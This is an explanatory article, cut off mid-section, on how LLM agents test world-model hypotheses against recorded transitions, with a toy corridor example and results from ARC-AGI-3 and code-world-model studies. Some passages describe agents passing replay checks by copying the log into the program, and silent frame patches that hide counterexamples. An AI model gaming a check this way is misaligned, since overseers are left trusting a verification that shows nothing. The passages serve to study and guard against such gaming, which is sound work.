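# Checking a language model's hypotheses against observed environment transitions before acting, and whether this reduces hallucinated plans

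## What the check compares, and the errors it is meant to catch

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions in an environment such as a website, a code repository or a game. The agent receives an observation, the model picks an action, and the environment's response becomes the next observation. The software that supplies the model's prompts, memory, tools and checks is called the *harness*.

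An agent is often not told how its environment works, so the model guesses (this button opens that door, this link leads to the checkout) and bases its plan on the guess. A wrong guess may cause no visible problem for several steps, and when the plan finally fails, the agent has no particular reason to suspect the step that caused the failure. Checking hypotheses against observed transitions can expose a wrong guess earlier. The agent or its harness records what each action did, works out what the guess would have predicted in each recorded case, and compares that prediction with what happened.

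### States, transitions and predictions

The *state* of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. An *observation* is what the agent sees of the state, which can be much less than the whole. For example, a shop's web page shows the basket but not the warehouse stock. A *transition* is a record of one step, consisting of the state or observation before an action, the action, and what the agent observed afterwards.

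A *world model* predicts what follows an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for agents that work through text, writes it as ŝ = M(s, a), where s is the current state as the agent sees it, a is an action the agent is considering, and ŝ is the predicted next state. M can be a list of rules in English, a program, the weights of a trained network, or a language model asked what would happen. The survey notes that many agents have no M that anyone could inspect, and go straight from observation to action. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) argues that language agents still make predictions implicitly. For example, an agent that sets off through a doorway has in effect predicted that the door is open.

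A *hypothesis* is a single claim about what an action does under stated conditions, so it covers less than a world model. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to lead to its goal, and a *rollout* is a sequence that it simulates inside the world model without acting in the environment. A *reward* is a signal, from the environment or an evaluator, of how well the task is going. Comparing a prediction with the record doesn't require a reward, because a transition shows what an action did whether or not the action helped.

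### A corridor with a door

A toy environment makes the comparison concrete. A corridor has six cells in a row, numbered 1 to 6. There is a door at cell 4, and the agent cannot enter that cell while the door is closed. The goal is cell 6. The agent has three actions, LEFT, RIGHT and PRESS, and it can always see which cell it is in and whether the door is open, so observation and state coincide. It has taken three steps so far:

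| Step | State before | Action | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1, closed | RIGHT | cell 2, closed |
| 2 | cell 2, closed | PRESS | cell 2, open |
| 3 | cell 2, open | RIGHT | cell 3, open |

Suppose the language model proposes four hypotheses about the door:

- **A:** PRESS opens the door from anywhere.
- **B:** PRESS toggles the door from anywhere, so that it opens a closed door and closes an open one.
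- **C:** PRESS opens the door only from cell 2.
- **D:** RIGHT opens the door.

A *replay check* compares each hypothesis's predictions with the transitions in the log. D predicts that the RIGHT in step 1 would leave the agent at (cell 2, open), but the log has (cell 2, closed). That transition is a *counterexample*, which is enough to reject D. A, B and C all correctly predict the only PRESS in the log, so the log can't yet distinguish them, although they disagree about what a second PRESS, or a PRESS from another cell, would do. The replay check is a *gate* if a hypothesis must pass it before the harness uses that hypothesis to guide action.

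### Wrong about the environment, wrong about a fact, or merely slow

Suppose the agent is back in cell 1 with the door closed, and it plans using D. In its world model, the first RIGHT opens the door and five RIGHTs reach the goal. In the actual corridor, RIGHT only moves the agent, so it gets to cell 3 and the remaining three RIGHTs do nothing. This is a *hallucinated plan* because it depends on an effect that the environment does not have. The term also covers plans that rely on a missing object or on an action the environment does not offer.

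The plan is based on a *hallucinated state*, a predicted state that differs from the real one. Song and Cai measure these in planning problems represented as graphs, where each node has a status such as pending, active or completed. Their hallucinated-state rate is the fraction of node statuses that the agent predicts wrongly. In the corridor example, predicting (cell 2, open) when the truth is (cell 2, closed) gets one of two items wrong, a rate of 50%. In Song and Cai's own example, an agent issues an action, predicts that a door has opened, and plans as though it had. The agent then fails to enter the next room, but may still rely on its original prediction.

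Small error rates add up over a long plan. If each step independently has probability p of a hallucinated state or an invalid action, the chance of at least one error in H steps is 1 − (1 − p)^H. For a 20-step plan with p at 5%, that is about 64%. Song and Cai offer the formula only as a reference point, because the steps may not be independent. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a door is open is likely to get the next prediction wrong too.

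Most discussions of hallucination in language models concern a different error, false statements of fact. If a model describes the corridor's red door as green, a reader can correct it by looking, without taking any action, and the error does not harm the agent unless a plan depends on the colour. An agent can also describe the corridor accurately and still walk into the closed door because it was wrong about what an action would do.

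Slow plans also need to be treated separately. From cell 1, the shortest route consistent with the log takes six actions: RIGHT, PRESS and four more RIGHTs. An agent that steps LEFT after opening the door and then walks the whole corridor takes eight. Its predictions may all be correct, in which case a check against transitions would find no error. The two wasted moves should not count for or against the check.

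### Games that come without rules

The corridor is easy because the four hypotheses are already given. A harder and widely used test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use some of five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game changes only when the agent acts, so each transition can be matched to an action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), each action returns only a text version of the frame and the current level, so the agent gets no running score.

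Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and 55 fully private for its competition. The public games are deliberately easier and do not include all the mechanics in the other games, so a good result on them may not carry over to the others. They still contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent built for such environments.

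The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level the agent completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical first-time human player needed by the number the agent took, and squares the result. In ARC Prize's example, a person needs 10 actions to complete a level, so an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A level score cannot exceed 115%. Each level's weight is proportional to its number, and an agent that finishes four of a game's five levels can score at most 66.7% for the game. The human baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, but ARC Prize later changed it to the median player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with such a strict baseline, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score.

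Only moves that reach the game count as actions. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count, so a replay check doesn't add to the total. An *experiment*, which is an action taken to learn which hypothesis is right, counts like any other action.

In the corridor, with a human baseline of six actions, the slow eight-action plan would earn 56%. The agent that trusts D never finishes and earns zero. But an agent that finishes very inefficiently can also earn close to zero. A low score alone doesn't show which happened, so someone has to read the agent's reasoning to find out.

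### What went wrong in 160 runs

ARC Prize did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. Both are older models, and later ones score far higher. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 81.2% on the standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

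The team reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games. They wrote out a strategy for each game as the correct answer, then had coding agents compare the model's reasoning with that strategy and look for where it went wrong. They looked for patterns across games for each model, then across the two models, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was making a correct observation but not using it to work out how the game worked. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had noticed that one key rotates the container, and by step 6 that another pours or dips paint. It never worked out how to combine the two to make the picture, and it scored zero. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 solved it.

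A replay check would not have prevented the failure in that run, because both of Opus's claims were correct and would have matched the log. Opus had no hypothesis about what the actions were for, and a check can only test claims that someone has made.

Both models also mistook the games for others, including Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as sand physics or as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle, and it treated another game, ls20, as Breakout when the real mechanic was combining keys. These errors are easier to check for, provided the agent first turns the analogy into a prediction. Breakout implies that a ball will bounce off a paddle, so a log in which nothing bounces is evidence against the analogy.

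Models also won some levels without learning how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false hypothesis that a click teleported the active character. ARC Prize attributes the win to coincidence and a forgiving level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus adapted its earlier hypothesis, now assuming that clicking each target would fill it, and the run never recovered. The game is hard for people too. Only three of ten solved it, and five finished one level or none.

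On the first level of ar25, Opus correctly saw by step 4 that movement was mirrored. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then it adopted rules about punching holes and needing a flip. The game contains neither rule, so a plan to punch a hole in ar25 is hallucinated in the strict sense.

ARC Prize concludes from these two games that models will carry a misconception forward without "an explicit check on why the prior level was won". The design of the games supports this, because the opening level is a tutorial easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. The designers put the chance at 1 in 355 for the first level of ls20. Winning such a level is therefore weak evidence for the agent's theory. The transitions observed in it are better evidence, but they may contain no counterexample if the level never tested the part of the theory that was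 wrong.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on one theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 produced more candidate theories, sometimes including the right one, but committed to none. In ar25, for example, it named the mirror effect, then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A check that eliminates hypotheses addresses Opus's error most directly, while for GPT-5.5 it could at best shorten the list of theories.

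ARC Prize calls the first failure the dominant one but gives no counts, and language models did the first reading of the traces. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning under the default set-up, so its traces come from a separate run designed to draw out explicit descriptions, while its official score comes from the standard run. The harness may also have caused some of the failures. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI changed both settings for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. An agent that cannot reread its own reasoning will have a hard time sticking to a theory, or noticing that it has already refuted one. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation and tested only its own newer model,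 so it is unclear how much of Opus 4.7's behaviour the harness explains. This uncertainty affects the general diagnosis more than the individual cases, since Opus's theory about clicking in ka59 was false whatever the cause.

### From Dyna to programs that a log can refute

Predicting before acting is much older than language models. Song and Cai trace it to Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. A Dyna agent learns a model of its environment from real transitions. Between real steps, it learns further from transitions simulated by that model. Later systems such as MuZero and Dreamer did this with neural networks. Observed transitions train these networks and can also be used to measure their accuracy, but the learned model is a set of weights, so a person can't read a rule such as "PRESS opens a door" from it.

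Language models made it possible to state the world model in words. In RAP, from 2023, the language model itself imagines the next state while it plans. This draws on a great deal of general knowledge but can also produce the hallucinated states described above. Other systems have the language model write the world model down, as rules in WALL-E or as executable code in WorldCoder and Code World Models. Li and colleagues describe the language model in this role as the author of the world model rather than the world model itself. A written program can be run over the whole log, and the line that produced a wrong prediction can be found and repaired. A language model's imagined next state can also be compared with the log, but the model may give a different answer the next time it is asked the same question.

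ARC-AGI-3 has become a natural place to try this. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against the history of play, and plans inside it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* noted that Astra had a similar habit of its own, writing game mechanics as compact logical rules in a shorthand it devised. Another option is to test ideas about a game's rules in short batches of actions, as the competition agents of Frieder (2026) do in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. They keep both the confirmed and the ruled-out rules in files that outlast the model's context window.

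## Writing a hypothesis that recorded transitions can contradict

How a language model words a hypothesis affects what a replay check can catch. The check rejected hypothesis D because D made a definite prediction about step 1 that the log contradicted. If the language model had written only that the door "responds to what the agent does", every transition in the log would have been consistent with it, and so would almost any transition the agent could observe later.

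### Four ways to write one guess

Hypothesis C holds that PRESS opens the door only from cell 2. A language model could write it in any of these forms:

| Form | Hypothesis C | What a checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "The button works only from the second cell." | Nothing, until a person or a language model turns the sentence into a prediction |
| Condition-action-effect rule | If the agent is in cell 2 and the action is PRESS, the door is open afterwards. | Transitions that meet the condition |
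| Operator | press: precondition at(cell 2); effect open(door) | The listed effect, and that nothing else changed |
| Program | A function that returns the next state (below) | Every transition, and whole sequences of them |

Free text is the easiest form in which to write a hypothesis, and it can include doubts and guesses about the goal. But a language model then has to interpret the text, and it may interpret the same sentence differently at different times. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise used by another agent, Memento 3, which keeps its rules in natural language and compiles them into code. Memento 3 accepts a change only if a language model judges the code faithful to the text and the code reproduces the log exactly.

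The rule in the second row needs no interpretation, but it leaves out part of C. If the agent presses the button from cell 5 and the door opens, that contradicts C, which contains the word "only", but it doesn't contradict the rule, which doesn't cover cell 5. To express the whole hypothesis, the language model has to add a second rule that the door stays as it was if the agent presses the button from any other cell.

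Operators come from classical planning, where they are often written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which dates from 1998. By convention an operator lists everything that changes, so this one also predicts that the agent stays in cell 2. The precondition is more ambiguous. A planner treats press as unavailable elsewhere, but the corridor lets the agent press anywhere, and the operator does not specify what happens when it presses in another cell. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) points out that this approach also needs someone to supply the predicates (here "at" and "open") and a controller that turns high-level actions into low-level ones.

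As a program, C looks like this:

```python
def step(cell, door, action):
    if action == "PRESS" and cell == 2:
        door = "open"
    target = cell + {"LEFT": -1, "RIGHT": 1, "PRESS": 0}[action]
    if 1 <= target <= 6 and not (target == 4 and door == "closed"):
        cell = target
    return cell, door
```

Only the first two lines of the function body concern the button. The rest describes walking, the two ends of the corridor and the closed door. Because the function must return a complete next state, the language model has to specify all of this, so logged transitions can contradict the function in more places. However, a mismatch may come from a line that has nothing to do with the button.

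### Replaying the log

Any form that yields a prediction can go through the same procedure:

1. Rebuild the starting state from the first recorded observation.
2. Apply the recorded action to that state inside the world model.
3. Compare the predicted result with the observed one.
4. If they agree, go on to the next transition. If they differ, stop and show the language model this first mismatch: the state, the action, the prediction and the observation.
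5. Have the language model revise the hypothesis.
6. Replay the whole log from the beginning, including transitions that matched before.

Each of the four door hypotheses must cover all three actions before it can be scored on every step. We complete A, B and C by adding ordinary walking, with RIGHT having no effect on the door. In the completed version of D, RIGHT moves the agent and opens the door, and PRESS does nothing.

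| Step | Observed | A, B and C predict | D predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2, closed | cell 2, closed | cell 2, open |
| 2 | cell 2, open | cell 2, open | cell 2, closed |
| 3 | cell 3, open | cell 3, open | cell 3, open |

A, B and C fit all 3 transitions, and D fits 1 of 3. The checker first shows the language model D's mismatch at step 1. The model might revise D so that RIGHT opens the door except from cell 1. This version matches step 1 but fails at step 2, where PRESS opened the door. If the model then revises D so that every action opens the door, step 2 matches but step 1 fails again. The checker replays all the transitions after each revision because resuming from step 2 would miss this failure.

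After the first transition, the checker can either reset the world model to the recorded state or continue from the state the world model predicted. The table above uses resets. If D continues from its own prediction instead, it starts step 2 with the door already open, PRESS does nothing, and the result matches the record by luck. D then fits 2 of 3 transitions. An exact check rejects D either way, but the fraction correct depends on this choice. Resetting keeps an error in one step from affecting later steps, but it requires the record to contain the full state. In many games part of the state is hidden, such as a counter or a room off screen, and the checker has to continue from the world model's own state.

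### Why a mostly correct program can be useless

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis published in 2024, was an early agent of this kind. It uses a language model to write a Python program that models the environment from interaction, revises the program when it doesn't match the collected transitions, and plans with it. According to Dainese and colleagues, WorldCoder keeps several programs and gives each one a probability distribution, Beta(1 + 5r, 1 + 5(1 − r)), where r is the fraction of tests the program passes. It draws a number from each distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. For a program that fits 2 of 3 corridor transitions, the average draw is initially 0.62, and for D it is 0.38. WorldCoder therefore usually repairs the better program, but it can return to the worse one if those repairs don't help.

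Dainese and colleagues developed a similar idea independently, which they called Code World Models. Their search method, GIF-MCTS, builds a tree of programs and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. At each point, the language model does one of three things. It generates new code from a partial program, improves a program after seeing a transition the program got wrong, or fixes code that crashes. The score is the average accuracy over N recorded transitions:

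A = (1/N) Σ (⅓[next state correct] + ⅓[reward correct] + ⅓[end of episode correct])

Each bracket equals 1 if the prediction matches and 0 otherwise. These logs contained rewards, unlike the corridor's. The language model also received a written description of the environment, which an ARC-AGI-3 agent does not get.

They tested the method on 18 standard reinforcement-learning environments, mostly with ten recorded trajectories each, and reimplemented WorldCoder for comparison. "Return" in the table is the reward a planner earned using the program, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the same planner using the true environment scores 1.

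| Language model and method | Accuracy, discrete actions | Return, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

These language models are long out of date, so the absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest. But return was below accuracy in every row, and the gap was more obvious in a further experiment on a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game where the player must match items to monsters. After ten calls, GPT-4 Turbo with GIF-MCTS produced a program with 71% accuracy but a return of 0.31. A WorldCoder program with 64% accuracy did slightly worse than random play. After 50 calls, GIF-MCTS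 reached 100% accuracy and a return of 1.00.

Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to wrong predictions of how episodes end, and logs rarely contain those endings. The corridor example has a smaller version of the same problem. If the checker scores the cell and the door separately, D gets 4 of 6 predictions right, a respectable 67%, but both errors concern the door, which the plan has to get through.

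The fraction of transitions a program predicts correctly still helps in choosing which program to repair next. It is a weak test for whether to act on a plan, because an average does not show whether the errors affect something the plan needs.

### Whole frames or selected variables

An exact check must still specify what has to match, and the strictest choice is everything on the screen. Rodionov (2026) built an agent around such a check in May, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gives the full prompts and interfaces for a simpler version that followed in July.

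The agent, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, works in a folder of files and has to write four pieces of Python: an engine that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, a function that reconstructs a level's initial state, a renderer that draws any state as a 64 by 64 grid, and a planner. The verifier replays every recorded attempt from level 1 up to the current level. For each attempt, it rebuilds the initial state, checks the first rendered frame, and feeds the recorded actions to the engine. After each action, it compares the predicted status (running, level completed or game over) with the recorded one. While the level is still running, all 4,096 cells of the frame must match too. The verifier compares only the frame on which the screen settles after any animation.

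A second program runs the planner on each completed level, simulates the resulting plan in the engine, and checks that the simulation ends with the level completed. This catches inconsistencies between the planner and the engine, but it adds no evidence about the game.

Cell-exact matching can reject a world model that has the mechanics right but one decoration wrong. Rodionov therefore gives the agent a separate override function for patching frames it cannot yet explain. The verifier reports any patch that changes a frame as a warning, and Rodionov's prompt describes such a patch as "modeling debt", meaning that a rule, object or hidden variable is probably missing. The agent can then continue with a partly understood game while the unexplained detail stays visible. A silent patch would be worse than no check, because it would erase a counterexample.

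Codex is told to run both programs after every change, but nothing enforces this. The controller that sends the prompts doesn't run the programs or read their output. The May agent solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, averaging 58.12%, and 8 with GPT-5.4, averaging 41.29%. Those scores come from verification, refactoring and planning together. In Rodionov's later comparison, the version with the verifier came first in every setting, sometimes narrowly.

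In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a complete simulator for each of four Atari games, but they check only the player's x and y position, which must be correct to the pixel. They argue that position is what varies with the chosen action, while enemies and items on fixed routes are easier to predict. The language model therefore does not have to reproduce every detail of the scene.

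In the corridor, however, the same choice would be a serious mistake, because D predicts the agent's cell correctly in all three transitions and would pass a check that compared only position. Leaving a variable out is safe only if no plan depends on it, and an agent that is still working out the rules may not know which variables its plans will depend on.

Averages over actions can mislead in a similar way. Dong and colleagues broke down their results by action in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game with ladders and ropes. The program predicted the player's position correctly 99% of the time when the player did nothing, about half the time after LEFT or RIGHT, and 1% of the time after UP. Accurate predictions for doing nothing are little help to a planner that needs to climb a ladder.

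### Continuous motion

Exact equality makes little sense for a robot arm whose simulated joint angle may be off by a thousandth of a degree at every step. Under an equality test, a near miss earns no more credit than a wild error. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, measure the size of the error instead. For a predicted value ŝ and an observed value s, they divide the difference by σ, the standard deviation of that variable's change in one step. They then take the root mean square over all n such errors:

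E = √((1/n) Σ ((ŝ − s)/σ)²)

A one-pixel error counts heavily for an object that usually moves half a pixel, and hardly at all for one that jumps fifty pixels. The program runs for five steps from an observed state, so an error that would be negligible after one step can grow.

Bai and Xiong also divide the work between a language model and a numerical optimiser. The language model proposes six programs that should differ in their physical laws, each with at most twelve named constants. The optimiser fits the constants to the recordings, and their method selects the program with the lowest five-step error on other recordings.

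Their arm task, Reacher, shows that the optimiser cannot repair an equation of the wrong form. The arm has two links, and the position of its fingertip follows from the two joint angles by trigonometry. Programs from six earlier methods treated the fingertip as a point that moves freely in the plane. This approximation can be close over one short step, since a small piece of an arc is nearly straight, but it fails over a longer sequence whatever constants are chosen. With the language model Qwen3.5, Bai and Xiong's method found the trigonometric law in every run and estimated the link lengths to within 3%. In the main comparison, it reached the target in 83.6% of trials, against 49.6% for the best earlier method. Qwen3-Coder never proposed the law, and its success rate stayed at 16.4%, the same as for a program that predicts no change.

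A program can also have a low prediction error and still be useless for choosing actions. Of the 72 programs that the earlier methods produced across the tasks, 27 gave the planner no way to rank actions. Some of these failed to load or crashed, and 16 made practically the same prediction whatever the action was. The last fault is easy to test for. Bai and Xiong reversed the action, or set it to zero, and checked whether the prediction changed.

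On average over four tasks, Bai and Xiong's reimplementation of WorldCoder succeeded in 33% to 53% of trials, depending on the language model, and GIF-MCTS in 20% to 44%. A baseline that predicts no change succeeded in 23%. Their own method succeeded in 50% to 65%, and in 77% to 91% with extra physics solvers and rounds of revision. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the older methods read transitions as text in a prompt, so they received only a sample of the recordings, and Bai and Xiong had to leave out the parts of those methods that explore online.

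An average error also hides rare events. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, 87% of the recorded contacts were with the bottom bar of the T. Pushes on the side faces, which rotate the block, were rare. Revising a set of hand-written contact rules based on the overall error led to 46% success. Revision that gave each face equal weight reached 80%. The runs that reached 80% also used recordings chosen to cover every type of movement and contact, and they picked programs by their error over 25 steps instead of five, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain. Equal weighting also cannot help with events that are missing from the log.

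### Transitions the language model has not seen

A match is weaker evidence if the language model was given that same transition when it wrote the hypothesis. Dainese and colleagues faced this risk on a set of programming problems, where each failed test came with its correct answer. The language model could have copied the answers into its program. So they scored programs on all the tests but showed the language model examples from only the first half.

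For world models, the equivalent is to hold back some transitions. Dong and colleagues generate several candidate simulators, run each on held-out transitions, and keep the one that predicts the player's position best. They then measured the chosen programs on the sessions that had supplied the material for writing them, and on a separate session of random play:

| Game | Sessions used for writing | Separate random play |
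|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| *Skiing* | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| *Alien* | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The *Assault* program had evidently captured how the player moves. The *Skiing* program was perfect on the first set but wrong almost a third of the time on the second, a drop that could not have been predicted from the first score. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because random play also leads to different situations from purposeful play. Memorisation and this difference in situations are both reasons to distrust the first column when an agent is about to enter new situations.

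When there are few transitions, holding some back can remove evidence the language model needs. After three steps in the corridor, for example, withholding the only PRESS would leave it with no evidence about the button. Each hypothesis can instead be tested on transitions recorded after it was written, which requires no extra steps if the agent is going to act anyway.

Step 5 of the procedure may not always help. Dong and colleagues tried giving replay failures back to the language model for another round of writing, but the gains were inconsistent across language models and did not justify the extra time, so they reported planning results from a single round. Some of the mismatches may have been impossible to fix, because they used deterministic programs to model some games that are not deterministic.

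The choice of examples made a larger difference. Dong and colleagues selected transitions in which objects appeared, disappeared or touched, and recorded only what changed. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this let them fit 279 transitions into the prompt, compared with 17 when they wrote out every state in full and in order. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the hypothesis, accuracy on 988 transitions from random play was 46% with the compact selection and 8% with the full records.

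### Programs that memorise the log

The easiest way to pass a replay check is to copy the log into the program. For the corridor, three lines of the form "if the state is (cell 2, closed) and the action is PRESS, return (cell 2, open)" reproduce every transition observed so far and score 3 of 3. But if the program returns the state unchanged in all other cases, it predicts that RIGHT does nothing in cell 3, so no plan made with it can reach the goal.

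The standard argument against such programs is the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(data | H), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the description the data still needs once H is known. A lookup table needs another line for every new kind of transition, while Hypothesis A covers any number of presses in one line.

Rodionov applies this as a working habit, without calculating any lengths. The prompts forbid the engine to load recorded observations and discourage rules for particular levels. They also tell the agent to assume the real game is simpler than its current program. Each time the agent hands back control, it receives a short request to simplify. From the second level on, it usually receives a series of four requests instead, which ask it to find rules that follow the recorded trajectories too literally, replace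 separate cases with one rule that takes a parameter, restate the whole game in a few sentences, and tidy the planner. The simplified program must then pass the replay check again.

Rodionov acknowledges that simplification can damage a partly correct model. A preference for simple rules is also not evidence about the environment. A is shorter than C because it lacks the condition about cell 2, so preferring simple rules means choosing A. But the log so far contains no press from any other cell, so choosing A relies on a guess about how designers of corridors tend to build doors.

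### A concept book that can block the next action

The Algebraic World Model, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most elaborate version of these ideas. While exploring a game, its agent keeps a *concept book*, a collection of small Python hypotheses. Each concept contains a plain-language claim, a scope that determines which transitions it applies to, the transitions that support it, and a checker. A concept may also have a predictor that computes the expected result.

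For each recorded transition, a checker returns TRUE if the transition agrees with the concept, FALSE if it contradicts the concept, and NA if it is outside the concept's scope. A crash or timeout counts as ERR. After every batch of actions, the harness checks every concept against every distinct transition recorded in that game. If any result is FALSE or ERR, the harness blocks the agent's next action until the agent revises or withdraws the concept. Because the harness runs the check automatically, the agent cannot forget to run it, which was possible with Rodionov's verifier.

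As a concept, C would have all PRESS actions as its scope. Its results on the corridor log would be NA, TRUE and NA. This is more accurate than "3 of 3" because the two RIGHT moves tested the description of walking and provided no evidence about the button. Pan and colleagues also score a concept only on transitions outside its supporting evidence, so if the language model proposed C because of step 2, C has no score yet. D's scope is RIGHT, and it gets FALSE on step 1, which would stop the agent from acting.

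Across the 25 public games, the agent wrote 742 concepts and withdrew 143 of them, or 19%. This roughly indicates how often a plausible guess proved wrong, although the agent may also have withdrawn some concepts because they were redundant.

The gate checks only for contradictions, so a vague concept passes, and so does an empty book. Pan and colleagues address this weakness when the agent later merges its concepts into a smaller set of rules. They corrupt recorded transitions, for example by replacing the result of an action with the state before it, and collect up to 120 of these false records per game. The merged rules must reject every false record that the original concepts rejected. In the corridor, a false record might show PRESS in cell 2 leaving the door closed. A, B and C all reject this record, but the vague concept "the door responds to what the agent does" would accept it.

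In the game lp85, the agent wrote eleven concepts about four kinds of button, then merged them into one rule, that pressing a button rearranges the tiles. The eleven concepts together had rejected 55 of the 120 false records, and the single rule rejected the same 55 and 21 more.

Another game, ls20, provides the best evidence that merging does more than simplify the hypotheses. Pan and colleagues froze the agent's hypotheses and tested them on screens it had never seen. The original concepts accepted only 67% to 70% of the valid transitions, although they had all passed the replay check. The merged rules accepted more than 99%. Most of the difference came from walking into walls, which uses energy in this game. The agent had recorded such a bump on only two levels, and its original concepts deducted energy for a bump only on those levels, while the merged rule deducted it on every level.

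With Claude Opus 5, the agent cleared all 183 public levels and scored 99.9%. The score covers only a final run of 7,448 actions, and the agent had already played 22 of the 25 games in earlier sessions. In total it sent 24,604 actions, more than the human baseline of 17,135, so the score does not measure how quickly it learned.

Pan and colleagues also translate the finished rules into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. This makes it possible to prove claims about every possible sequence of actions, including ones the agent never tried. The researchers made two levels of the game sc25 impossible to win by reducing the action budget. In all six runs, the agent proved that its model contained no winning sequence within the budget.

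In two of those runs, however, the model's rules were too restrictive, so the agent overstated the minimum needed to win by one unit on one level and ten on the other. When Pan and colleagues told the agent only that a lower minimum existed, it found and corrected the faulty rules within four more attempts.

A proof also records which rules it depends on. This helps locate the faulty line, which a mismatch alone does not identify. Pan and colleagues planted one wrong rule in a model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a transition that contradicted the model. It succeeded in 29 of 42 runs when given the list of rules behind the proof, and in 16 of 42 without it.

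## Deciding what counts as validation when there is no reward

Hypotheses A, B and C all pass a replay check against the corridor log, but at most one of them is true. An agent therefore needs a standard for how much agreement with observed transitions, and what kind, a hypothesis must show before a plan depends on it. The agent often has to apply that standard without a reward.

### Why a correct prediction is evidence

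The environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent believes. A hypothesis that rules out some responses can therefore fail a test, and passing a test that it could have failed is evidence for it. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two hypotheses H and H′ and an observation o:

odds of H against H′ after o = odds before o × P(o | H) / P(o | H′)

The formula compares hypotheses without using reward. In step 1 of the corridor, the door stayed closed. That result has probability 1 under A and 0 under D, which rules out D, however plausible it seemed beforehand. In step 3, all four hypotheses predict what happened, so the ratio is 1 and the match favours none of them.

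It also explains why the observation that suggested a hypothesis cannot confirm it. Suppose the language model reads step 2, in which PRESS opened the door, and writes A to explain it. A would match step 2 even if it were false, because the model would have discarded any version that didn't. Step 2 narrows the list of candidates by counting against D, but B and C match it as well as A does, so it gives no reason to prefer A to them.

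*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can fit recorded transitions much better than it predicts new ones. The researchers gave language models recorded transitions from a small simulated software project and asked for a program that reproduced its rules. The program from a 30-billion-parameter coding model reproduced about 90% of the transitions the model had seen, but predicted only 33% of separate test transitions, which were chosen to exercise every branch of the true rules. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, which came from random actions and rarely reached the states in which one of the rules had a visible effect.

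### EvoBelief's standard

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes an agent with an explicit standard for when a hypothesis may guide action. Each hypothesis H has the form

H := (C ∧ A ⇒ Y)

where C is a condition, A an action or procedure, and Y an effect that the agent can observe. (These letters are unrelated to the corridor hypotheses.) In the researchers' running example, heating a compound above about 80 °C decomposes it. Anyone can test such a claim by establishing C, doing A and looking for Y.

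The agent forms a new hypothesis when an outcome contradicts its prediction, or when it doesn't know something that would change its next action. At first the hypothesis has no *authority*, the researchers' term for permission to influence a prediction or plan, and can only motivate an experiment. If several explanations fit the unexpected outcome, the agent can keep them all as rival hypotheses.

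Later transitions then test the hypothesis, and each test has one of three outcomes:

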